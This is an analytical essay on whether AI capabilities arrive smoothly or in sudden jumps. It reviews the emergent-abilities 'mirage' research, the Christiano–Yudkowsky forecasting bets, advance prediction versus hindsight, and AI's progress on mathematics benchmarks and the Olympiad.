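Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, so the formula divides the range of 85 by the median step of 10 and gives 8.5. Four evenly spaced scores give 3. The formula becomes unstable when small models score close to zero. Scores of 0%, 1%, 2% and 90% give 90, but 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 90% give 900, although hardly anyone would call the second series ten times as sudden. AI Impacts' method of counting years of progress has the same problem when the earlier rate of progress it divides by is close to zero.

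Large gaps in size between the models tested can also make progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The last step, which looks like the jump, covers almost four doublings in size, while the first covers only a little more than one. Measured in logits, accuracy rose more slowly in the last step, by about 1.0 per doubling compared with 1.9 in the first.

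### Three tests of the "mirage" explanation

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Even if the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with model size, a score that requires every token to be right will rise late and steeply, as it did for the 20-step task. They tested the idea on arithmetic, BIG-bench and image models.

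*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. The paper then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this metric, the models improved gradually with size.

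They also kept accuracy as the metric and generated more test problems. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing every problem on a 100-problem test, so it looks incapable. On 10,000 problems it would get about ten right. With the larger tests, all four models beat chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the theory predicted.

The larger test is better evidence for gradualism than the change of metric because it showed the smaller models improving on accuracy, the measure already in use. Token edit distance is harder to defend. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may be only one token away from the right answer, even though it is wrong by 7,000.

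Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer's team plotted the larger tests on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. That rise would matter to someone who needs correct sums, but a forecaster has good reason to use the logarithmic scale, because it also shows the smaller models improving. The more serious weakness is that there were only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so nobody can tell what happens at the sizes in between.

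In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined which metrics produced emergence in BIG-bench. Using breakthroughness, they found possible emergent abilities on at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-sorted list. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

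That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If 90% of all its tasks used them, we would expect them to account for about 90% of the emergent ones even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer's team also used a strict cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, it was a breakthroughness above 100, which would exclude the series that rises from 20% to 90% at the end.

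Switching metrics on the same task is a more direct test. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced LaMDA's all-or-nothing score on multiple-choice tasks with the *Brier score*, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns, the jumps disappeared. But the comparison covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues say one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump even on the original metric.

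In the third test, Schaeffer's team tried to create emergent abilities where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily when scored on single images, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to classify three in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce the effect, but not how many of the published cases it explains.

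Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Their university's coverage, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, was bolder and included a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments do not support that claim, because they deal with tasks for which researchers already had a test and a scoring rule. Foreseeing AGI would require knowing which tasks matter and what underlying score each one requires.

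### When only complete success counts

Smooth improvement on a metric that gives partial credit matters little if partial success is worthless. For example, a password with one wrong character doesn't work, even though its edit distance from the correct one is small. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments of AI have thresholds of this kind.

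A theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the general case. A model has an underlying score that rises steadily with the logarithm of its scale:

z = *a* log *s* + *b*

The model solves a problem when z is above a threshold τ. If every problem has the same threshold, the model's success rate goes from 0% to 100% at a single scale.

Problems on a real benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose their thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The success rate then goes from 10% to 90% as z rises by about 2.56σ, which requires multiplying the scale by e^(2.56σ/a). If σ is half of *a*, that factor is 3.6, and a single new model could raise the score from 10% to 90%. If σ is twice *a*, the factor is about 170, and the score would climb over several generations of models. An ability therefore appears abruptly when the problems are similar in difficulty, even though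 z rises at the same rate in both cases.

The source of the threshold also matters. In the photograph experiment, the researchers chose a cutoff that would produce a jump, but in an attack on a bank's computers, the bank's defenses determine the threshold. A better metric might help the bank anticipate the attack, but it would not make the first successful break-in less sudden.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

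Wei's team had anticipated the objection about scoring. On three tasks in which models write out an answer, they tried metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. All of the metrics showed a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics too. In their simulations, both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends on matching runs of four words. The jumps Wei's team found are therefore weak evidence against the mirage explanation.

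Wei and colleagues also measured loss on the answers to six BIG-bench tasks. Loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was near chance, which favors the mirage explanation. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose. So at least part of the smooth improvement did not come from getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

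The Brier score can mislead in the same way. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it learns to assign 25% to each option, its score halves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found something like this in practice. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens of training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss on the training text fell to about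 2.2.

The researchers then replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability that a model assigned to the correct option began to rise only at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option equal probability. This weakens the LaMDA test, since a Brier score may fall smoothly even while the model learns nothing about the answers.

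Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until loss fell below a threshold, then rose gradually as loss fell further. Extrapolating from the flat scores would not have predicted the rise, but continued testing would have shown it beginning.

The threshold is also specific to their training text and tokenizer, so a loss of 2.2 has no special meaning for other models. Even copies of a single base model can have similar losses but different abilities. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training two copies of a Llama model on Basque text, adding some English for one of them. The two copies predicted Basque text almost equally well, but the one trained with English gained eight points on Basque test questions within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain.

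Some changes within a training run are abrupt even on a continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models learn to use earlier words in a passage to predict later ones. Researchers measure this by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. In the models they studied, this difference changed sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the models formed internal components that find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what came next. Overall loss showed only a small bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures of a model's output shifted together during training.

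Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarize, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, models memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share or model size, the models learned the biographies. The change was sharp in loss as well as in accuracy. Gu and colleagues propose that a model has limited capacity and that training allocates it where it reduces loss most, so the model learns rare facts only when it is large enough.

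### The same model trained many times

Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training run with different random starting points. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs formed two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with model size. A separate experiment retrained parts of existing language models 80 times, and two groups also appeared there in a continuous measure of loss.

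This explains how two researchers could see different curves for the same task. One might get a failed run at one size and a successful run at the next, and report a jump. Another might average 200 runs and report steady progress. But a company that trains one very large model has only one result, and nobody can observe the probability of success, which is the quantity that changes smoothly, from a single run.

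Sun and Wang (2025) pooled results from thousands of publicly listed models and, by Berti's account, found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That counts against the idea that sudden jumps are common across the field. But the models differed in design and training, so sudden improvements at different sizes could have averaged out in the pooled data. The result is therefore good evidence about the average model but much weaker for any one model family.

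Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence but not all, and the evidence supports this. All-or-nothing scoring and small tests hid part of GPT-3's progress in arithmetic, but some transitions during training appear even in loss. The clearest abrupt changes come from small models and artificial tasks, so they don't show that the most important abilities will arrive suddenly.

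### Hidden progress during training

Some researchers have looked for smooth progress inside the network instead of in its answers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on single odd-or-even tasks like the 500 that Michaud and colleagues combined. If the answer depends on three bits out of 100, the network must find the right set among 161,700 possibilities. Its error stays flat for a long time and then drops.

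Barak's team showed that each round of training slightly strengthened the network's response to the right bits. If the network had instead been searching at random until it got lucky, no measurement could have given warning. Progress was continuous, but "invisible to loss and error metrics". Both sides in 2021 had treated loss as the smooth quantity, but in this case loss jumped.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inner workings of a network that had learned clock arithmetic, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. These networks first memorize their training examples and fail on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rises sharply, which is called *grokking*.

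Nanda's team found that the trained network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations. They could then measure how much of this mechanism was present at each earlier stage of training. The mechanism grew steadily while accuracy on new examples was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as the mechanism finished forming and the network lost what it had memorized.

These measures are better than a metric someone happened to find that gives a smooth curve, because they track the mechanism that produces the ability. But the choice was still post hoc, since the researchers had to examine the finished network before they knew what to measure. Barez and colleagues say that researchers typically analyze a mechanism after training and then look for it in copies saved at earlier stages. Yudkowsky had expected people to find such measures after a jump, and had asked whether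 anyone could have used them beforehand.

Once researchers have defined a progress measure post hoc on a finished network, they can apply it to a new network learning the same task and predict when accuracy will rise. If the prediction is right, the measure has passed the test that Christiano proposed. Such predictions are hardest to make for an ability that no network has yet, because there is no finished mechanism to examine.

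The mirage paper is open to the complaint Yudkowsky made in 2021, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance after GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was well known. They had a reason to choose it besides its smoothness, since it is roughly proportional to the error rate per token. They also argued that some of the jumps other people reported could have appeared by chance. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes as many as 88,000 combinations.

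### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues (2024) developed a method for predicting when abilities that small models do not show at all will emerge. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell's team gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. They measured how far the point of emergence moved with different amounts of extra training, then extrapolated to where it would be with no extra training. This predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

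A factor of four is small compared with the steps developers have taken. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, used almost 14 times as much computing power as the next largest. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability spanned a factor of 1,000, but only for problems that small models could already solve occasionally. Snell's approach has a much shorter range, but it applies to abilities that start at zero. It also requires examples to train on, so it only works for abilities that someone has already thought of.

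Wu and Lo (2024) found another way to predict improvement while the average score is still flat. They sorted exam questions into ten levels of difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. For a while these changes canceled out, so the average stayed flat. Wu and Lo predicted the later rise better by fitting easy and hard questions separately than by fitting an S-shaped curve to the average. Berti and colleagues note that the method has mostly been useful for multiple-choice questions and that it sorts the questions using results already available.

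For at least one ability, reciting a particular passage from the training text, researchers have set up the forecasting problem in advance. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages a large model would memorize, using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. They could name a passage beforehand and check afterwards whether the model had memorized it. Barez and colleagues call this kind of forecasting underdeveloped for broader abilities that matter to safety, and say that almost all the evidence for early warning signs inside networks is retrospective.

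## What must a claim of continuity name in advance?

Christiano answered the charge of hindsight by offering to bet. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people with Christiano's views. Looking back could not settle who had been surprised, because each man could persuade himself that events fit his own view. Christiano wanted predictions on the record so they could have a better argument in five years.

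### The offers

Christiano said he would bet on any quantity Yudkowsky named, preferably one related to AI. He suggested benchmark scores, spending on AI, the size of laboratories, revenue from translation or self-driving cars, and which company would make a given advance. He expected Yudkowsky to overestimate how often measurable trends break and to underestimate how much of AI's profit would come from areas that were already profitable. Christiano added that if they agreed about the near future, then in five years Yudkowsky shouldn't say "and see how much the world looked like I said?"

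Yudkowsky held Christiano to the same rule. He said forecasters have to predict a development like GPT-3 beforehand, ideally in public, and that being unsurprised in retrospect was not enough. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for predicting it beforehand. He also thought Christiano could publish his view of the next five years without needing an opponent, and get credit if it came true.

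Christiano replied that one person's forecasts are hard to judge alone. If someone lists 20 surprising events and two happen, nobody can tell whether the forecasts were good. He would rather have Yudkowsky give a surprising event a 20% chance, answer with 5% himself, and repeat this for five events. If none of the five happens, that result is 2.4 times as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's. If two happen, the evidence favors Yudkowsky by almost ten to one.

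Each quiet period is therefore weak evidence for gradual progress, and a rare surprise can outweigh the evidence that has accumulated. A single event or uneventful year settles very little. Yudkowsky made this point after conceding that Christiano had come out ahead on EfficientZero. If progress is jerky, he wrote, Christiano will still win small points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky will win back more every year or two.

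### Why few bets followed

The two eventually gave probabilities for one question, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Most of their other attempts stalled.

One reason was that both men forecast the near future by extending trends. Yudkowsky wanted to use ordinary forecasting to bet against Christiano's unusually orderly picture of the world, but Christiano planned to use it too. Yudkowsky then asked where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Christiano was willing to bet against them on AI, but neither man had a list of the superforecasters' predictions available.

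Yudkowsky's view was also compatible with many outcomes that it did not predict. When he said that the final phase of AI development might start in 2022, he meant that he could not rule it out. He expected more trends to break than Christiano did, but could not say which. When he guessed about a particular ability, he said that a model of GPT-3's size ought to be able to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker. He gave no date, and Christiano did not find the idea surprising.

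The event Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about most would also come too late for anyone to collect on a bet. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow normally until a very powerful AI killed everyone, and Rohin Shah remarked that the two seemed to agree on basically everything before that point. Christiano tried to get around this by giving a more than 25% chance that the economy would grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years at some time before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked close enough, but the bet could still take more than 20 years to resolve.

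Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble with the wording even when they disagreed about the nearer future. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky guessed that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI had "freedom-of-the-road". Christiano asked what that meant, and whether it was much more ambitious than self-driving taxis and trucks. Yudkowsky worried that self-driving cars might reach $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche without getting any better, and that chatbots in China might already have passed $1 billion.

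### A bet on many trends at once

Cotra proposed a way for Yudkowsky to bet that some trends would break without saying which ones. The two sides would choose *N* performance metrics and extrapolate how each one changes with model size. Yudkowsky would win if more than *K* of the metrics broke upward from these trends within two or three years.

Suppose the basket holds 20 trends, and Christiano gives each a 5% chance of breaking upward while Yudkowsky gives each 20%. If the trends are independent, the chance of four or more breaks is 1.6% by Christiano's numbers and 59% by Yudkowsky's. Three or fewer breaks would favor Christiano by 2.4 to one. A few years of data could shift opinion considerably.

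The trends would not be independent, though. A new network design can improve translation, programming and question answering in the same year, so 20 related trends might amount to only a handful of separate bets. The two sides would have to choose a varied set of trends, or agree beforehand how to count several breaks that share a single cause.

Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that he and Christiano could agree on what counted as a "break". He also thought that choosing a benchmark would make a smooth result more likely, because researchers work to raise the scores that people watch. He expected such scores to stay on trend while losing their connection to the ability they were supposed to measure. He thought their real disagreement would show up better across many benchmarks over time, but he feared that the two of them would look up the same data and arrive at similar probabilities.

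### What would count against each view

They made more progress by asking which events would count against their views. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power, when finding the idea took little work compared with what had already gone into the problem. He said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind matched the best existing translation system the following year with a tenth of the computing power.

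Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, would have met that standard when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Christiano thought it probably would not, then looked at the paper. By his reading, the transformer had cut the computing power needed for translation about 100-fold from English to German and about tenfold from English to French. Because he had named his threshold of four before he checked, this result could count against his view, and he admitted that it did, though only as one data point among many. He still expected such gains to shrink as the field became more crowded.

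Christiano also said he would worry if AI could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. Yudkowsky said that spending $50 billion on one model would make the world look a little more like the one Christiano described, and spending $10 trillion would make it look much more like it. Salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary good programmers would also move the world in that direction. But he noted that Christiano had not said when any of this would happen. These events could therefore count as evidence for Christiano's view if they occurred, but Yudkowsky could not cite their absence as evidence for his own.

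Yudkowsky also suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Christiano gave a proof before that point a one-in-three chance, taking sustained world growth of 7% a year as the threshold. Yudkowsky put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end came within about five years and 65% if it came later. On those rough numbers, a machine proof before fast growth would favor Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.

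### Why advance predictions count for more

Philosophers call building a theory to fit known results *accommodation*, and they have long debated whether successful prediction is better evidence for a theory. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that it often is, because of *overfitting*. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point, but it then fits the random errors too and predicts new data badly.

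If the scores in five successive years are 10, 21, 29, 41 and 50, the best-fitting straight line passes close to all five points and predicts about 60 for year 6. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five, but predicts 35. Someone who judged the two only by their fit to past scores would choose the polynomial, even though the scores have been rising by about 10 a year.

A correct prediction is a sign that the forecaster did not overfit. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, the date of a theory matters because it is evidence of how someone arrived at it. If we can see that a person who fitted a curve afterward chose a simple one and did not overfit, prediction loses most of its advantage. A gradualist can therefore legitimately graph the past, but needs to show how many metrics and curves were available and why the ones used were the natural choice.

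In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr called a related problem "HARKing", short for hypothesizing after the results are known. A researcher notices a pattern, invents a hypothesis to explain it, and reports the hypothesis as if it had come first. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) applies the idea to AI research, where people may try many methods on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. It adds that researchers can do the same with metrics or datasets, and quotes Kerr's warning that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors into theory". A Type 1 error is mistaking chance for a real pattern.

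If each of 20 independent metrics has a 5% chance of showing a false pattern, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

An analyst who named one metric beforehand would have had only a 5% chance of being fooled, whether they were looking for a smooth line or a jump.

An analyst's choice of metric can depend on the data even if the analyst tries only one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Someone who graphed the strength of Go programs in stones after AlphaGo might honestly have drawn only one graph. If the graph had jumped in stones but not in Elo, the same person might have thought Elo was the obvious choice. Asking how many graphs the person drew would not reveal whether the choice of metric depended on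 the data.

Psychologists' usual remedy is *pre-registration*, which means publishing the research question and method of analysis before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes it for studies that build predictive models. A public forecast about AI can serve the same purpose if it leaves few decisions for later.

### What a claim has to fix

Christiano's claim about machine translation was nearly complete. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow more like twofold than tenfold annually. He then defined gradual growth by predicting that most of the total increase, on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the value grew less than threefold.

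He did not say when to stop counting. Suppose the value doubles for two years, grows tenfold in the third, and then doubles every year again. After four years, the three doublings have multiplied it by eight, less than the tenfold growth in year three, so his prediction fails. After five years, the doublings have multiplied it by 16, so his prediction succeeds, even though the jump in year three is the same size.

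A forecaster who wants others to be able to check a claim has to settle at least seven things. Most of the cases below come from disputes about past progress, where leaving one of them open changed the answer:

| What to fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Metric, with its scoring rule | A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts scores 20% with one attempt, but about 89% if the best of ten counts |
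| Set of tasks | Leaving out one Atari game cuts EfficientZero's lead from 2.8 times the previous best score to 2.0 times |
| Horizontal axis | Much of the first AlphaGo's lead disappears on a plot against the computing power used in play |
| Curve | The Royal Navy's ships show eleven moderate jumps against a straight line or exponential, and none against a hyperbola |
| Baseline period | AlphaGo Zero's lead, before corrections, is 11 years if the comparison starts in 2012 and 14 if it starts in 2015 |
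| Size of a break | The 2026 lead of four and a half years in OpenAI's loss is a break under a three-year rule, but not under a ten-year one |
| End date | The invented translation series fails Christiano's test after four years and passes after five |

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* shows how much detail it takes to define a test in advance. For a programming benchmark, only a model's first answer counts, and a program must pass every test case. A robot must wash dishes, unload them from an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. One reader wanted the bet to be void if the main laboratories deliberately slowed down.

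The bet's precision helped expose mistakes. After a breakthrough on one of the benchmarks, one of the people offering the bet came to think he would probably lose. Their side also admitted in a comment that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen the predictions were poor. If they had predicted only that AI was "not close" to human ability, nobody could have corrected them so quickly.

### A complete example

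Time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of task they can complete, make a convenient example. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. With an invented starting value of 10 hours, a gradualist could write:

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, the longest 50% time horizon of any publicly released model will stay within 12 months of a line that starts at 10 hours and doubles every 6.5 months. The horizontal axis is the release date. The rate comes from record-setting models released between 2019 and 2025. The tasks are a named set of software tasks, unchanged since 1 January 2027. I give this claim a 90% chance.

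The line reaches 36 hours at the start of 2028 and about 129 hours at the end of that year. A model released on 1 January 2028 with a time horizon of 150 hours would refute the claim. A year without progress would also refute it, because the record would still be 10 hours when the line had reached 36. The tasks must include some long enough to measure 150 hours, or the test could not detect a jump.

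The 12-month limit matters because a gradualist who used AI Impacts' threshold of ten years would run almost no risk of being proved wrong. Ten years suits slow trends, such as the size of ships. At one doubling every 6.5 months, ten years is more than 18 doublings, so a model would have to reach about 360,000 times the trend line's value to count as a break.

A claim of continuity must also name its curve. Kwa notes a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI able to do any task would have an infinite time horizon. But there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shrink. In one forecasting model, varying this assumption moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. To make a testable claim, people who expect this acceleration have to say in advance how much shorter each doubling will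 be than the last. Otherwise they can fit the acceleration to whatever happens.

Stating a probability makes the claim useful in an argument because readers can then calculate how strongly each outcome would favor one side. If the gradualist gave the claim a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 60%, the evidence would favor the gradualist by 1.5 to one if the claim proved true, and Yudkowsky by four to one if it proved false.

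### Claims of a jump

Claims of discontinuity need the same details. In January 2016, after learning that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the next sign of short timelines might be "a similar discontinuous jump in machine programming ability". He wrote that the jump would let AI do things people had considered impossibly difficult for it, but would not bring it to human level.

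He deserves some credit for naming programming in advance, but he did not specify a benchmark, a baseline, a date or the size of the jump. Someone could cite almost any impressive coding system of the next decade as the jump, and someone else could draw a line through its predecessors and call the progress continuous. He could make the claim falsifiable by predicting that, within three years, the share of problems solved in a named set will rise in a single year by as much as the earlier trend would have produced in five.

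"Some trend will break" is also too weak a prediction, even with a date. If gradualists give each of 20 independent trends a 5% chance of breaking, they already put the chance of at least one break at 64%. Someone who believes in jumps has to predict more breaks than gradualists expect, or larger ones. Under Cotra's rule, they can predict more than *K* breaks in a fixed basket of trends without knowing which trends will break.

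### Does this favor what is easy to measure?

Yudkowsky mainly objected that the rules favor quantities that are easy to write down. People want to know when humans will land on the moon, he said, and they could not have predicted that from a smooth trend in brain size over the last million years. A gradualist could win every bet on benchmarks and still be wrong about the abilities that matter.

Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could propose any other measure, which is easier if people can judge the result. Cotra suggested betting on how much sense people thought language models made. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a translation program. Christiano replied that his median forecast was a system about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person who listens and then types out the translation.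 A panel of judges could decide both Cotra's and Yudkowsky's questions without a benchmark.

Abilities that nobody has thought of are harder to bet on. Christiano predicted how an argument about them would go. No metric that people were tracking would jump, Yudkowsky would point to a new application, and Christiano would say that it wasn't very valuable. But Christiano also offered a measure that works without knowing the application, which is to compare a technology's revenue with earlier spending on it. He would not be surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year, but it would seem crazy to him if someone spent $1 billion and then brought in $100 billion a year.

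That measure would still miss an AI that takes power without selling anything, which is what Yudkowsky feared most. Christiano's answer therefore directly tests only abilities that people can describe or will pay for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who mostly shared Yudkowsky's view, thought that even a hundred scored forecasts about ordinary AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. But he and Yudkowsky believed that progress in machine learning was very hard to predict, so he said they would change their minds if someone predicted it extremely well for years without the benefit of hindsight.

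## Was AI's advance in mathematics smooth or abrupt?

Mathematics is a good test of the dispute because, between 2021 and 2023, several people recorded forecasts of benchmark scores, medals at a school competition and the solution of famous open problems. AI beat most of these forecasts, in one case by decades. Its progress may have been abrupt, or steady but at a pace few people expected.

### The Olympiad bet

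The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms of their bet. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could earn gold on that year's problems within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance of this at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%.

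Yudkowsky had first talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed a few more months. Christiano explained, on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this outcome.

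Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard" (sudden) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A silver or bronze medal, which he thought much more likely, would not change his mind. He added that the bet provided little evidence about extrapolating trends, since there was "~no trend to extrapolate", or about progress in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving.

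In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model worked without tools or internet access (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). Christiano confirmed that the market should pay those who had bet on gold.

Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result favors him by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that would have favored Christiano by only 1.1 to one (92% against 84%). Christiano had planned to respond to a win by raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the two-to-one ratio.

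The bet was still a rough test. Christiano acknowledged that neither man had very careful views on the question. He had also warned that, with four contests to choose from, one would probably have problems that suited machines. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes a contest much like that. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The models might not have won their medals if the difficulty had been spread more evenly.

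Christiano correctly predicted that AI probably would not solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but the result depended on his rule for choosing that problem. Problem 6 usually counted as the hardest, but problem 3 counted instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's solved it.

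Even after AI came close to gold in 2024, traders in the prediction market were unsure it would win it in the last contest. They put the probability at 69% in July 2024, after DeepMind's systems solved four problems, but at 45% a year later, a week before OpenAI's announcement.

### Other forecasts made in advance

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group ran a contest to predict record scores on four AI benchmarks. As Steinhardt explains in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), forecasters gave probabilities for what the record would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best model at the time answered about 7% correctly, and the forecasters expected 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so bold, and was not sure his own range would have reached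 50%.

A Google model scored 50.3% on MATH by the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. Two of the four results that year fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. That autumn, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted" in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*.

In a larger exercise in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters and experts gave the score that AI reached on MATH chances of 9.3% and 21.4%, respectively.

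In 2021 Christiano offered to bet against superforecasters on AI. His 8% forecast for the Olympiad was almost the same as the experts' and about 3.5 times the superforecasters'. He lost to Yudkowsky on this question but would have beaten the superforecasters by a wider margin.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The typical answer was that this was decades away. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Only one Millennium problem had been solved before, by a human.

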